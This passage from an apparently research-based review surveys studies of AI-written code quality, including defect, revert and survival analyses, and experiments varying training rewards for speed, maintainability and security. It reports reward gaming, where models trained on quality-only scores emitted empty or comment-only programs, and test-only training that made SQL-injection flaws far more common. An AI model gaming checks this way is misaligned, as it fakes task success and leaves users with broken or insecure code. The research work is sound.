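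The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly compared 608 open-source repositories before and after AI adoption, which they dated from developers' saved conversations with AI assistants. They found no broad deterioration in the share of commits that fix bugs or in the results of automated builds. They had no matched comparison group, so wider trends could have hidden a decline. Complexity could also have risen, since neither measure would detect it.

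Companies may have different results from open-source projects. He and colleagues suggest that volunteers can easily drop a frustrating tool, while employees may have to keep using it. But companies may prevent some debt through mandatory review and dedicated testing staff. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that two thirds of the repositories had no committed instructions or settings for AI tools. They didn't measure the quality of the companies' code, so the link they found between instructions and complexity comes only from open-source projects.

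## Defects followed over time

Some researchers track what happens to AI-written code after it enters a project by following individual commits and pull requests that carry an AI tool's signature. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they count different things as defects.

### Four ways to count a defect

Suppose a coding agent writes a function that records customers' payments, and the function silently ignores any error from the bank. An analysis tool flags the error handler the same day. If the bank's system never fails, nothing more happens. If it does fail, payments go missing from the company's records, which is a failure in service. A developer may then fix the function or revert the commit, which undoes the whole change. The same fault can therefore appear in all four of these counts, or in only one:

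| Outcome | What researchers count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged issue | Warnings from an analysis tool | Some warnings are harmless, and tools miss most design faults |
| Bug later fixed | Later changes that correct a defect | Nobody has found some bugs yet, and descriptions of changes can mislead |
| Revert | Later changes that undo an earlier one | Developers often repair a fault instead of undoing the change |
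| Failure in service | Incidents, failed releases, reported defects | It is often unclear which change caused the failure |

### Issues in 302,600 AI commits

The largest study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), counts flagged issues in GitHub commits with explicit traces of an AI tool, such as a bot's login or a line naming the tool as co-author. It includes only repositories with at least 100 stars and the five tools with more than 10,000 such commits each. The October 2026 version covers 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories. Earlier versions gave higher figures that people still widely quote.

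The researchers ran static analysis on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files that each commit changed, once on the version before the commit and once on the version after it. They left out tests and documentation. If a warning appeared only in the later version, on a line that the commit had changed, they counted it as an issue that the commit introduced. They found 484,366 of these:

| Type | Issues | Share | Commits affected | Most common problem |
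|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | Error handlers that catch every kind of error |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | Variables that the code never defines |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | File paths that an attacker might manipulate |

The share of commits that introduced at least one issue was 7.5% for GitHub Copilot, 9.4% for Devin, 10.9% for Cursor, 11.5% for Claude and 14.8% for Gemini. These rates imply an overall share of 9.9%, but the paper gives 9.1%, so the two figures must come from slightly different counts. Claude's commits introduced the most issues on average, though, with 1.95 each compared with 1.39 for Gemini's. Developers use the tools for different work, so neither ranking compares the models fairly.

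The issues are also very concentrated. Commits that introduced any issues averaged 17.5 each, and all the correctness issues came from about 0.5% of commits. One large commit can generate hundreds of warnings, so the total is a poor guide to a typical commit.

AI commits removed 439,817 code smells, 7,069 more than they added. But they added more correctness issues than they removed, and about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed.

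The near-balance between introduced and removed code smells depends on the counting rules. The researchers counted introduced issues only on changed lines but removed issues anywhere in the file, which favors removals. They also excluded commits that only deleted code, which lowers the count of removals because those commits can remove issues without adding any. Either rule could account for the 1.6% difference.

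### How many issues survived

Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its repository. They matched the rule and the surrounding code, because line numbers shift as a file changes. The survival rate is the share of tracked issues that they found again:

survival rate = 105,364 / 464,900 = 22.7%

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present | Survival rate |
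|---|---|---|---|
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |

The share of issues that remain is not far lower for the oldest ones, as would be expected if developers removed issues at a steady pace. This suggests that most issues disappear within weeks and the rest stay for a long time, which would fit the Cursor study, where warnings stayed high after the burst of new code had ended. However, each row of the table covers different commits, probably written with different models, so the table can't be used to follow one group of issues over time.

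Individual defects vary just as much in how long they last. Within hours, developers of the web-archiving program ArchiveBox corrected an error handler that hid every failure. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, an undefined variable that could crash the program lasted 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, which was still in the repository when the study ended.

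The 77.3% of issues that disappeared in Liu and colleagues' study is not a repair rate, because an issue can disappear without being fixed. If somebody deletes or rewrites the whole file, its issues count as gone. The study also searched all branches of each repository, including side branches where developers try out changes. An issue on an abandoned branch would count as gone because it would never reach the latest version.

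### How accurate the counts are

Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. All 99 commits they could verify carried an AI tool's signature. Of 99 flagged issues, 85.9% were real problems. At that rate, roughly 68,000 of the 484,366 issues are false alarms.

The survival label was correct for 84.8% of the sample. The published percentages imply that the method found 39 of the 48 issues that had survived (81.3%) and wrongly reported 6 of the 51 that had disappeared as surviving (11.8%). Since most issues in the full dataset had disappeared, the second kind of error matters more there. If the same error rates held throughout, the true survival rate s would satisfy

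0.227 = 0.813 × s + 0.118 × (1 − s)

which gives s = 0.16. This correction is rough because the sample is small. It also contained twice the dataset's share of apparent survivors, so it may not be representative. Still, the true rate could easily be several points away from 22.7%.

The study's most important limitation is that it has no human comparison group. Liu and colleagues decided against one because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so supposedly human commits may contain AI-written code. Their results show which issues AI commits introduce and that many of these issues last, but not whether people would have introduced fewer or removed them sooner.

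Two other studies do compare security warnings in agents' code and human code, and they disagree. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many warnings per line of source code as human commits, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. Kraishan searched added code for eight kinds of risky pattern and found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and in 4.6% of human ones. Kraishan's data end in July 2025 and Xia and Miller's in May 2026, and the studies used different detection rules.

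### Bugs that developers later fixed

A later bug fix is stronger evidence of a fault than a warning, because somebody thought the problem worth correcting. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, took merged pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. They looked for later pull requests that were merged within 30 days, edited one of the same files and were classed as fixes in the dataset. They then used a language model to classify whether each of these corrected the earlier change. Its classifications agreed with a human judge's about as well as two human judges' had agreed with each other.

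Over the full period, 22.9% of agents' pull requests had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. In the months that also had human data, the verified rate was 3.68% for 2,012 agent pull requests and 2.34% for 4,063 human ones, a raw difference of about one extra fix for every 75 merged pull requests. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for humans' (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

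Some of the gap may reflect working habits. A person who spots a mistake before merging can correct it in the same pull request, and the correction isn't counted as a later fix. Someone who merges an agent's work within minutes will correct the same mistake in a new pull request, which is counted, though the mistake may have been in the main code for only an hour.

Xia and Miller tracked every line added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and recorded when a later commit changed or deleted it. At the end, 75.8% of the lines written by AI agents were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of those written by humans. The comparison is misleading because the agents' lines were newer on average and had had less time to change.

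The researchers therefore calculated hazard ratios. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in two groups, here agent-written and human-written lines of the same age in the same repository. A ratio of 1.5 means that, among lines still unchanged, the event is 50% more likely to happen to an agent's line than to a human's in the next short period.

| Event | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
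|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

Overall, lines written by agents changed about as often as lines written by humans, but bug fixes changed the agents' lines more often. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The difference appeared soon after merging and then stayed roughly constant.

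Weak review may explain part of the problem. Across projects, each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review was associated with a 6% higher hazard ratio for agents' code, as the deployment explanation predicts. But the evidence is limited. The ratio covers all changes, not just bug fixes, and together the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

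They also found that when the share of a project's code written by agents was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit the next month was a correction were about 8% higher. The controls they list for this model don't include the calendar month, so anything that raised both AI use and bug fixing over the year could have produced the same link.

### Why survival studies disagree

Studies disagree about how long AI-written lines last. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines lasted longer than human lines in the same repositories, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab reanalyzed the same 854,139 lines from 215 repositories in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) to see how much such results depend on the method.

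They varied how to follow a line when it moves, whether renaming a variable counts as a change, whether each line or each pull request counts once, and several other choices. This gave 44 analyses for agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, and 44 for Devin, which works more independently:

| Code from | Lasted longer than human code | No clear difference | Changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
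| Supervised agents | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Devin | 1 | 40 | 3 |

For supervised agents, the method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same projects.

For Devin, the result depended mainly on how Rahman and colleagues calculated uncertainty. A simple analysis treats a team's single decision to delete a 5,000-line component as 5,000 independent events. With that method, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with human code across all repositories found that Devin's code changed sooner. That number fell to three when the researchers allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, too few to detect a difference of less than about threefold within repositories.

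Code that lasts longer is not necessarily better. Developers may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to touch it. The reason for a change is more informative than how long the code lasted, but harder to establish.

Rahman and colleagues classified 5,303 later commits in several ways. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgments, partly because they counted any commit whose message began with "fix" as a bug fix, even if it only tidied the formatting. Language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. After correction for the models' errors, bug fixes and similar repairs made up about 24% of the commits that changed code, whether supervised agents, Devin or people had written that code.

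They also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective changes on their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when they relied mainly on keyword rules and 1.37 when they used language models, and neither result was statistically significant. A change of classifier can therefore easily reverse the result. This doesn't refute the original finding, because Xia and Miller's classifier matched one author's labels far better than these keyword rules did, and 1.37 is well within Xia and Miller's interval.

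Together, these studies make it more likely than not that agents' code from 2025 and early 2026 needed more bug fixes than human code. The best estimates are around 50% to 60% more, but the lower ends of both intervals are close to no difference.

Studies also differ on who does the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code opened 69.6% of the verified fixes. Rahman and colleagues counted later changes of every kind and found that people made 87.7% of them. In Xia and Miller's data, people made slightly more than half of the bug-fix changes to lines written by agents. Even when an agent writes the fix, a person may have had to notice the bug and ask for the fix.

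An agent that changes its earlier code is sometimes continuing unfinished work rather than repairing a defect. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 commits in which Devin changed code it had written earlier and 20 in which Copilot did the same. Fourteen of Devin's commits continued the original task or a series of similar tasks, compared with 6 of Copilot's.

### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

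*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of them as AI-written.

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over this period, and it didn't rise when individual developers began using AI. But the number of reverts rose. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

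Developers therefore reverted more changes in total, even though reverts were a smaller share of their work. The smaller share doesn't seem to come only from added low-risk work, because the additional pull requests were larger and included proportionally more features and bug fixes.

Of the types of pull request the researchers compared, bug fixes grew fastest, to 2.6 times the earlier number per developer, while new features grew to 2.1 times. The company may have been fixing new bugs written by AI or clearing a backlog of old ones. The researchers had no records linking fixes to causes. In a rough check, they found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work.

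Review changed much more than the revert share. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Less human review could let through more faults, which would not lead to reverts before somebody noticed them. He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they did not measure defects, incidents or maintainability.

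A pull request with the AI label was about 6 percentage points less likely to be a revert, meaning one that undoes an earlier change. This figure doesn't measure how often developers later reverted AI-written code.

Kraishan's revert rates for public projects were below the human rate for Codex and above it for Devin. Besides the weakness of relying on commit messages, these rates may include reverts of other changes, because the study searched all later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. Files that many people edit would show more reverts regardless of who wrote the original code.

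Xia and Miller's estimate for reverts is inconclusive, with an interval from 43% fewer to more than three times as many. None of the three studies shows a general rise in how often developers revert AI-written code.

### Defects and failures in service

Companies have better records of serious failures than public repositories do, but rarely share them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, used the development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an assistant similar to Copilot. They applied difference-in-differences to defect severity and defect density (the number of defects relative to the amount of code).

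Adoption did not significantly reduce defect density, but the defects that occurred were more severe. The results also depended on how developers used the assistant:

| Use | Defect density | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions in a chat | Higher | Higher |
| Accepting code completions | Lower | Higher |

The deployment explanation predicts a difference between two ways of using the same assistant. But developers may turn to the chat for difficult tasks, which produce more defects with or without AI.

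The higher severity with code completion may not mean a larger number of severe defects. Suppose a program has ten defects, two of them severe. If code completion prevents four of the minor ones, two of the remaining six are severe. The severe share rises from 20% to 33%, although the number of severe defects is unchanged.

Surveys cover many more companies. DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, asks developers about their AI use and about delivery instability, or how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs. It surveyed people worldwide in June and July 2025 for its report *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*. Of the respondents, 95% relied on AI and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive, but 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated.

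RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst firm, compared DORA's 2025 survey results with the previous year's. AI use was associated with lower delivery throughput in the earlier survey but higher throughput in 2025, and with greater instability in both. DORA estimates that if two people have the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability but also better organizational performance. These associations between survey answers can't show whether AI-written code caused releases to fail.

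Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) relies on telemetry, data that software tools record automatically, rather than on people's impressions. It covers two years and 22,000 developers, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Bugs per developer rose 54%, incidents per pull request more than tripled, and 31% more pull requests merged without any review. Faros AI sells engineering analytics, so it benefits when managers worry about the problems its product measures.

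These increases are much larger than any in the academic studies, but the method gives reasons for caution. Faros AI had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed the same, so the figures include the effects of anything else that changed over the two years. It also left out metrics without a statistically significant link to AI use. The increase in bugs is partly due to volume, since developers also completed 34% more tasks. The figures imply about 15% more bugs per task (1.54 / 1.34). Greater volume can't explain the rise in incidents per pull request, though changes in how teams record incidents might.

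Faros AI and DORA also disagree about whether good engineering practices help. DORA concludes that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so teams with strong practices should suffer less. Faros AI reports that quality fell just as much in those teams. Xia and Miller's finding on unreviewed pull requests partly supports DORA's view, but it comes from open-source projects and concerns changes to code rather than failures.

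### A record of about a year

No study here follows a large body of AI-written code for two years. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tracked each pull request for 30 days, and Kraishan for 90. Xia and Miller's data span 13 months, but they could follow only the earliest lines for that long. The study of 802 developers covers 28 months, but most of the AI-written pull requests date from the last year. In Liu and colleagues' data, fewer than 5% of the tracked issues were more than nine months old.

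Long-term defect rates are unknown. Technical debt may take years to create much extra work, because the amount depends on how often people need to change the code. Most existing data also come from models that companies have since replaced, so a five-year record of their code would be weak evidence about the code current models write.

Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, propose a way to study technical debt over time without waiting for future releases. They plan to have agents fix problems that developers of established projects fixed before 2021, then compare how technical debt grows from release to release in the two versions. They have published the plan but no results. The models may have seen the original fixes in training, which would make their code look more like the human code than it would on new problems.

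Waiting for a longer record also weakens the comparison between AI-generated and human code, because code that people wrote without AI is becoming harder to find. Xia and Miller point out that some of the "human" lines in their data probably came from AI suggestions that left no trace. This makes the two groups look more alike than they are, and the problem will grow as unmarked AI use spreads.

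## Experiments that change what models are rewarded for

If rewards for passing tests cause the faults in AI-written code, changing the reward should change the code. Several research groups have changed the reward for small and medium-sized open models, and the code changed too, often by a lot. There is less evidence that test-based rewards made the code worse, and the clearest example concerns security.

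### Adding quality to a test-based reward

A reward based only on tests gives the same score to the slow duplicate finder that compares pairs and the fast one that uses a set. Giving partial credit for each test passed doesn't fix this, and Li and colleagues found that it can favor brute-force programs that pass many tests over nearly correct ones that need only a small fix.

A reward can favor the better program only if it includes something besides the tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combine two scores in a system called REAL:

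reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if an analysis tool finds no problems and 0 otherwise. The weight α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the tool flags the pair version for its nested loops but accepts the set version. The model also writes a buggy set version that passes 60% of the tests, and an empty function that passes none but contains nothing to flag.

| Program | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
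|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair version | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Set version with a bug | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Empty function | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Group average | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Training makes programs that score above the group's average more likely. With α = 0.2, the set version scores highest and the pair version is still above average. With α = 0.5, the working pair version falls below average while the buggy program stays above it. With α = 0.8, even the empty function is above average, so the model would learn to write more empty functions.

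A gate avoids this problem by counting quality only when the program works. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *ACECode*, use one to reward speed:

- passes every test: 0.5 + 0.5 × min((reference runtime / program's runtime)^k, 1)
- fails a test: −0.3
- doesn't compile: −0.5

The exponent k controls how steeply the reward falls for slow programs. With k = 1, a program as fast as the reference earns 1 and one that takes four times as long earns 0.625. Even the slowest working program earns more than any broken one. Masud and colleagues recommend this arrangement for secondary goals.

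### Training for speed

Researchers can also train a model to write faster code without a reward, by giving it fast programs to imitate. For *EffiCoder*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected 65,710 programming tasks in five languages from public training sets. They had several models write solutions to each task, ran every solution, and kept the one that used the least time and memory. In the Python part of the data, the original solutions took 1.14 seconds on average and the selected ones took 0.31.

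After training on the selected solutions, the average runtime of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's code on EffiBench fell from 0.31 to 0.16 seconds, counting only the problems it solved both before and after. Its pass rate rose from 44.8% to 57.7%. Some of that rise may have come from copying stronger models, since GPT-4o wrote some of the candidate solutions. The runtime figure is also uncertain because EffiBench's inputs are small.

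ACECode used reinforcement learning with the gated reward above. Its data came from 797 LeetCode problems, split between training and testing. For each reference solution, Yang and colleagues took the fastest of up to 15 popular human answers. They trained four models of about seven billion parameters:

| Model | Programs that became faster | Typical runtime | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
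|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 | 72.3% | −5.0% | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 61.2% | −0.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |
| WaveCoder | 65.4% | −10.9% | 42.9% | 43.7% |
| Magicoder | 67.9% | −7.7% | 49.2% | 56.4% |

Most programs became faster, but only slightly. The pass rates are consistent with a test set of only about 126 problems, in which case WaveCoder solved one more problem than before and Magicoder solved nine more. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the models to imitate the reference solutions, the pass rate fell for three of the four. EffiCoder's success with imitation may therefore depend on its much larger and more varied set of examples.

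*RLPF* (2026) measures speed against two programs for each task, a slow baseline and an expert's solution. It scores a correct program by how much of the gap between the two the program closes, with small bonuses for passing certain thresholds. This makes rewards comparable across tasks, whether the expert's solution saves a few percent of the running time or nearly all of it.

### The same model under different rewards

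The most informative experiment on code speed comes from Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Inria, the French computer science institute. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, they trained copies of the same models on the same 1,000 or so contest problems for the same number of steps, and varied the tests and the reward.

The researchers first gave correct programs a higher reward for running faster, but this barely worked. The original tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so random variation hid real differences in speed. Timing was also unreliable on the computers running the training. When the researchers repeatedly timed unchanged programs there, the programs' rank among human solutions moved by an average of 41 percentage points. They therefore wrote tests with much larger inputs and timed programs on separate machines.

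They then compared three rewards. The standard reward was given for passing the original tests, and the second for passing a larger set that included the new tests with large inputs. The third also required a program to rank in the fastest 30% of human solutions, and gave all other programs −1. The last column of the table counts only programs that were correct and ranked in the faster half of the human solutions.

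| Model | Reward | Correct | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| | More and larger tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| | Tests and speed | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% |
| | More and larger tests | 60.0% | 28.7% |
| | Tests and speed | 55.7% | 39.6% |
| CWM 32B | Original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% |
| | More and larger tests | 71.5% | 35.6% |
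| | Tests and speed | 70.2% | 50.4% |

Larger tests alone helped a little, and the speed requirement helped much more. The problems and training budget were the same, so hurried users or missing instructions cannot explain the difference.

Chambon and colleagues report that the speed reward preserved correctness. This is true compared with the original tests, but compared with the better tests, Qwen 2.5 32B lost 4.3 points of correctness. When another version of the reward gave partial credit to correct but slower programs, the same model was correct on 59.6% of problems and both correct and fast on 36.3%, so most of the speed gain did not require giving up correctness.

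When the experiment rewarded only passing tests, the share of correct programs from Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 49.2% to 54.8% between steps 1,000 and 10,000, while the share that were both correct and fast went from 22.2% to 21.1%. That fall could be chance, since repeated runs of the other two models varied by about 1.4 points in either direction. Among correct programs, the share that were fast fell from 45% to 39%, perhaps because fast code was harder to write for the newly solved problems. Test-based training evidently improved correctness without teaching the model to write faster code. With the speed reward, the share that were both correct and fast rose from 23.4% to 39.6% over the same steps.

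The way the researchers combined speed and correctness mattered greatly for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Its correctness fell to 35.8% when they added the two rewards together, so that a fast but wrong program still earned some reward, and to zero when they rewarded only speed. Adding the rewards lowered the correctness of CWM, a stronger model, by only about two points. Chambon and colleagues also cite Afterburner, an earlier system that added its rewards in the same way. Its code became more efficient overall, but the share of its solutions that were slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

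The speed gains carried over to LiveCodeBench, a different set of problems. The researchers compared the median-speed working program from each version of CWM, and the one from the speed-trained version was faster in 83% of comparisons. The speed-trained version had a pass rate of 53.9%, compared with 56.4% after standard training.

### Rewarding code that passes an analysis tool

REAL applies the same approach to maintainability and security. For maintainability, Yao and colleagues used MyPy, which checks Python code for missing or inconsistent type annotations. These labels show whether an input is a number, text or something else. They trained on 2,038 programming problems and tested on 519.

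One of their security datasets had 339 database tasks for training and 85 for testing. A program is vulnerable to SQL injection if it pastes whatever a user types directly into a database command, because an attacker can then insert commands of their own. Ordinary tests don't detect this fault because they imitate ordinary users, who don't type commands.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder using three rewards: tests only, quality only, and both. These results are for the largest model, which has seven billion parameters. "Clean" means that the analysis tool found no problems.

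| Reward | Python: passes tests | Python: clean | Python: both | Database: passes tests | Database: clean | Database: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and quality | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

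On the Python problems, the test-only reward raised the pass rate and left maintainability almost unchanged. On the database tasks, it made the code far more vulnerable to SQL injection. The model's code was free of this flaw on 75 of the 85 tasks before training and on only five afterwards. For the two smaller models, the share of tasks with injection-free code fell from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%.

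This is the strongest published evidence that test-based rewards push a model towards careless code. Yao and colleagues don't explain the decline, but one possible reason is that pasting the user's text into the command is the simplest way to build a query that returns the right answer. The effect may be unusually large because the dataset was small and every task allowed the same shortcut. On a broader set of security tasks, the seven-billion-parameter model's share of clean code fell only from 39% to 35%.

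A model trained with the combined reward did about as well on tests as one trained with the test-only reward, and nearly as well on quality as one trained with the quality-only reward. In this setup, a model could learn to annotate its functions and build its queries safely while still solving the problem.

### How models game a quality score

Rewarding quality alone can teach a model to write clean code that doesn't work. In early experiments on another dataset, Yao and colleagues found that a model learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments, which earned a perfect quality score because there was nothing to flag. On the Python problems, 99.8% of the smallest model's programs were clean after quality-only training, but only 4.4% worked, down from 19.7%. The seven-billion-parameter model kept most of its ability to write working programs.

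Subtler gaming is harder to detect. A programmer can satisfy a type checker by labeling every input "Any", which gives the next reader no information about the input's type. A score that only counts missing annotations is the same whether the label is "Any" or a useful type. Kadam notes the same weakness in other studies, where automated fixes satisfied the analysis tool but not human reviewers.

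In REAL, the model therefore learned to satisfy MyPy, which checks only a small part of maintainability. MyPy doesn't measure duplicated code, oversized functions or whether a change fits the rest of a project. Satisfying it is also easy to learn, because the same kind of annotation works in every function. Still, training was much more effective than instructing the model to write maintainable code, which raised the seven-billion-parameter model's clean share from 15.8% to only 23.1%. A more specific instruction to add type annotations might have done better.

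### Rewards that don't run the code

*Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, May 2026) compared five rewards for training diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly refining a corrupted draft instead of producing it from left to right. One of the rewards was based on Pylint's overall score. On hard problems, these models rarely pass any tests early in training, so a test-based reward gives them little to learn from.

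| Reward for DiffuCoder | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| Code can be extracted from the answer | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Valid syntax | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7% | 60.2% | 13.8% |

All of these percentages measure whether the code passes tests, not whether the Pylint reward made it cleaner. They suggest that a model can learn from a static-analysis reward without losing correctness, but this result is less impressive than it looks, because a reward just for putting the code where a program could find it did almost as well on HumanEval. On the other two benchmarks, the Pylint reward beat the test reward by less than one point.

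Analysis tools can check only what somebody has written a rule for. Reward models offer a more flexible alternative. A reward model is a language model trained to score answers, usually from pairs in which one answer is better. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, trained a set of them to judge code by correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability together. Their training data included more than 350,000 pairs of programs, many from GitHub commits in which a developer had improved a single file. The training pushes the score of the preferred program above that of the other:

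probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the model gives A a 73% chance of being better.

On readability and maintainability, the largest Themis model picked the better program in 87.6% of pairs. The best of the other models tested reached 75.5%. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model specialized in code, scored 46.4%, slightly worse than guessing. Using such a model to reward readability would mostly add noise.

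Themis provides a usable score for maintainability, which removes one practical obstacle to rewarding it. But most of its readability pairs treat a developer's later version as the better one, after language models confirmed the purpose of the change. The pairs don't measure how long people take to understand or modify the code. The published accuracy was also measured on existing programs. A model trained to maximize the score might write code that looks readable in ways no developer in the data tried.

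### Flawed examples and long answers

Test-based rewards are only one part of training, and other parts could produce the same faults. Most simply, models may imitate flawed human code. Before building their main dataset, Huang and colleagues trained models on several datasets of varying efficiency. The runtime of the training code correlated at 0.972 with the runtime of the code the models then wrote. Slower examples therefore led to slower output, though the correlation doesn't show how large the effect was.

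Imitation may also explain some security faults. Kadam describes an experiment that put GitHub Copilot in situations where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ programs. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the corrected version, but less consistently than a human developer would have.

REAL's results suggest the same for type annotations. Only 15.8% of the seven-billion-parameter model's Python programs were clean before the test-only training, and that training barely changed the share. Most human-written Python has few annotations, so the model may have learned to leave them out. But the model had already been through its maker's own training, so the experiment can't rule out an earlier reward as the cause.

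The length biases in preference training and GRPO may cause wordy code. Kadam cites research that traced much of the improvement in reward during preference training to longer answers. A model rewarded for longer answers could learn to add comments, checks and helper functions that nobody needs.

GRPO's bias comes from the way the algorithm spreads its adjustment over an answer. The original version divides by the number of tokens, the short fragments of text that a model writes:

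adjustment per token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, each token receives −0.0058 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.00145 in one of 400. The model is pushed less strongly away from each token of the long answer, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Correct answers tend to get shorter, because a short one gets a stronger push per token. Chambon and colleagues removed this bias by dividing by the same fixed number for every answer instead of by the answer's length.

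The link between either bias and code quality is conjecture. Much of a modern model's answer is reasoning that doesn't appear in the finished program, and according to Kadam nobody has directly measured whether longer reasoning leads to longer code. The older models that Cotroneo and colleagues tested wrote much shorter functions than humans did, which a general bias towards length would not predict. In SlopCodeBench, the growth in verbosity came almost entirely from repeated code, and neither bias specifically favors repetition.

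### A remedy is not proof of a cause

The speed and REAL experiments show that changing the reward can change code quality even when the model and its tasks stay the same. But a quality reward would work equally well against a habit the model had picked up from human programmers, so its success doesn't show that a test-based reward created the fault. Comparing a model before and after test-only training is better evidence. Such training left the code's speed and type annotations roughly unchanged but made SQL injection vulnerabilities much more common.

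These results also come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, working on short problems. The largest companies may have trained their models with very different rewards. Chambon and colleagues write that training for correctness has not made models write reliably fast code, and Paul and colleagues say that the later stages of training have largely neglected non-functional quality. Both statements are based on published research, not on the private training of commercial models. Differences in code structure between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could reflect different rewards, but without details from the companies this is a guess.

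Reward experiments have not yet tested the faults that matter most for long-term maintenance. No published experiment appears to have trained a coding agent on a sequence of changes to the same project, once with a test-based reward and once with an added penalty for duplication or oversized functions. Comparing both versions with the model before this training would show whether the test-based reward worsens code structure and whether the penalty improves it. The experiment would also need a measure that is not part of the reward, such as how much work the next change takes, because an agent can lower its duplication score by rewording a copied function instead of reusing the original.

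## Experiments that change how models are used

Most teams can't retrain the model they use, but they can change what they ask of it, how many attempts they request and what they check before merging. If the faults come from how the model is used, these changes should improve the same model's code.

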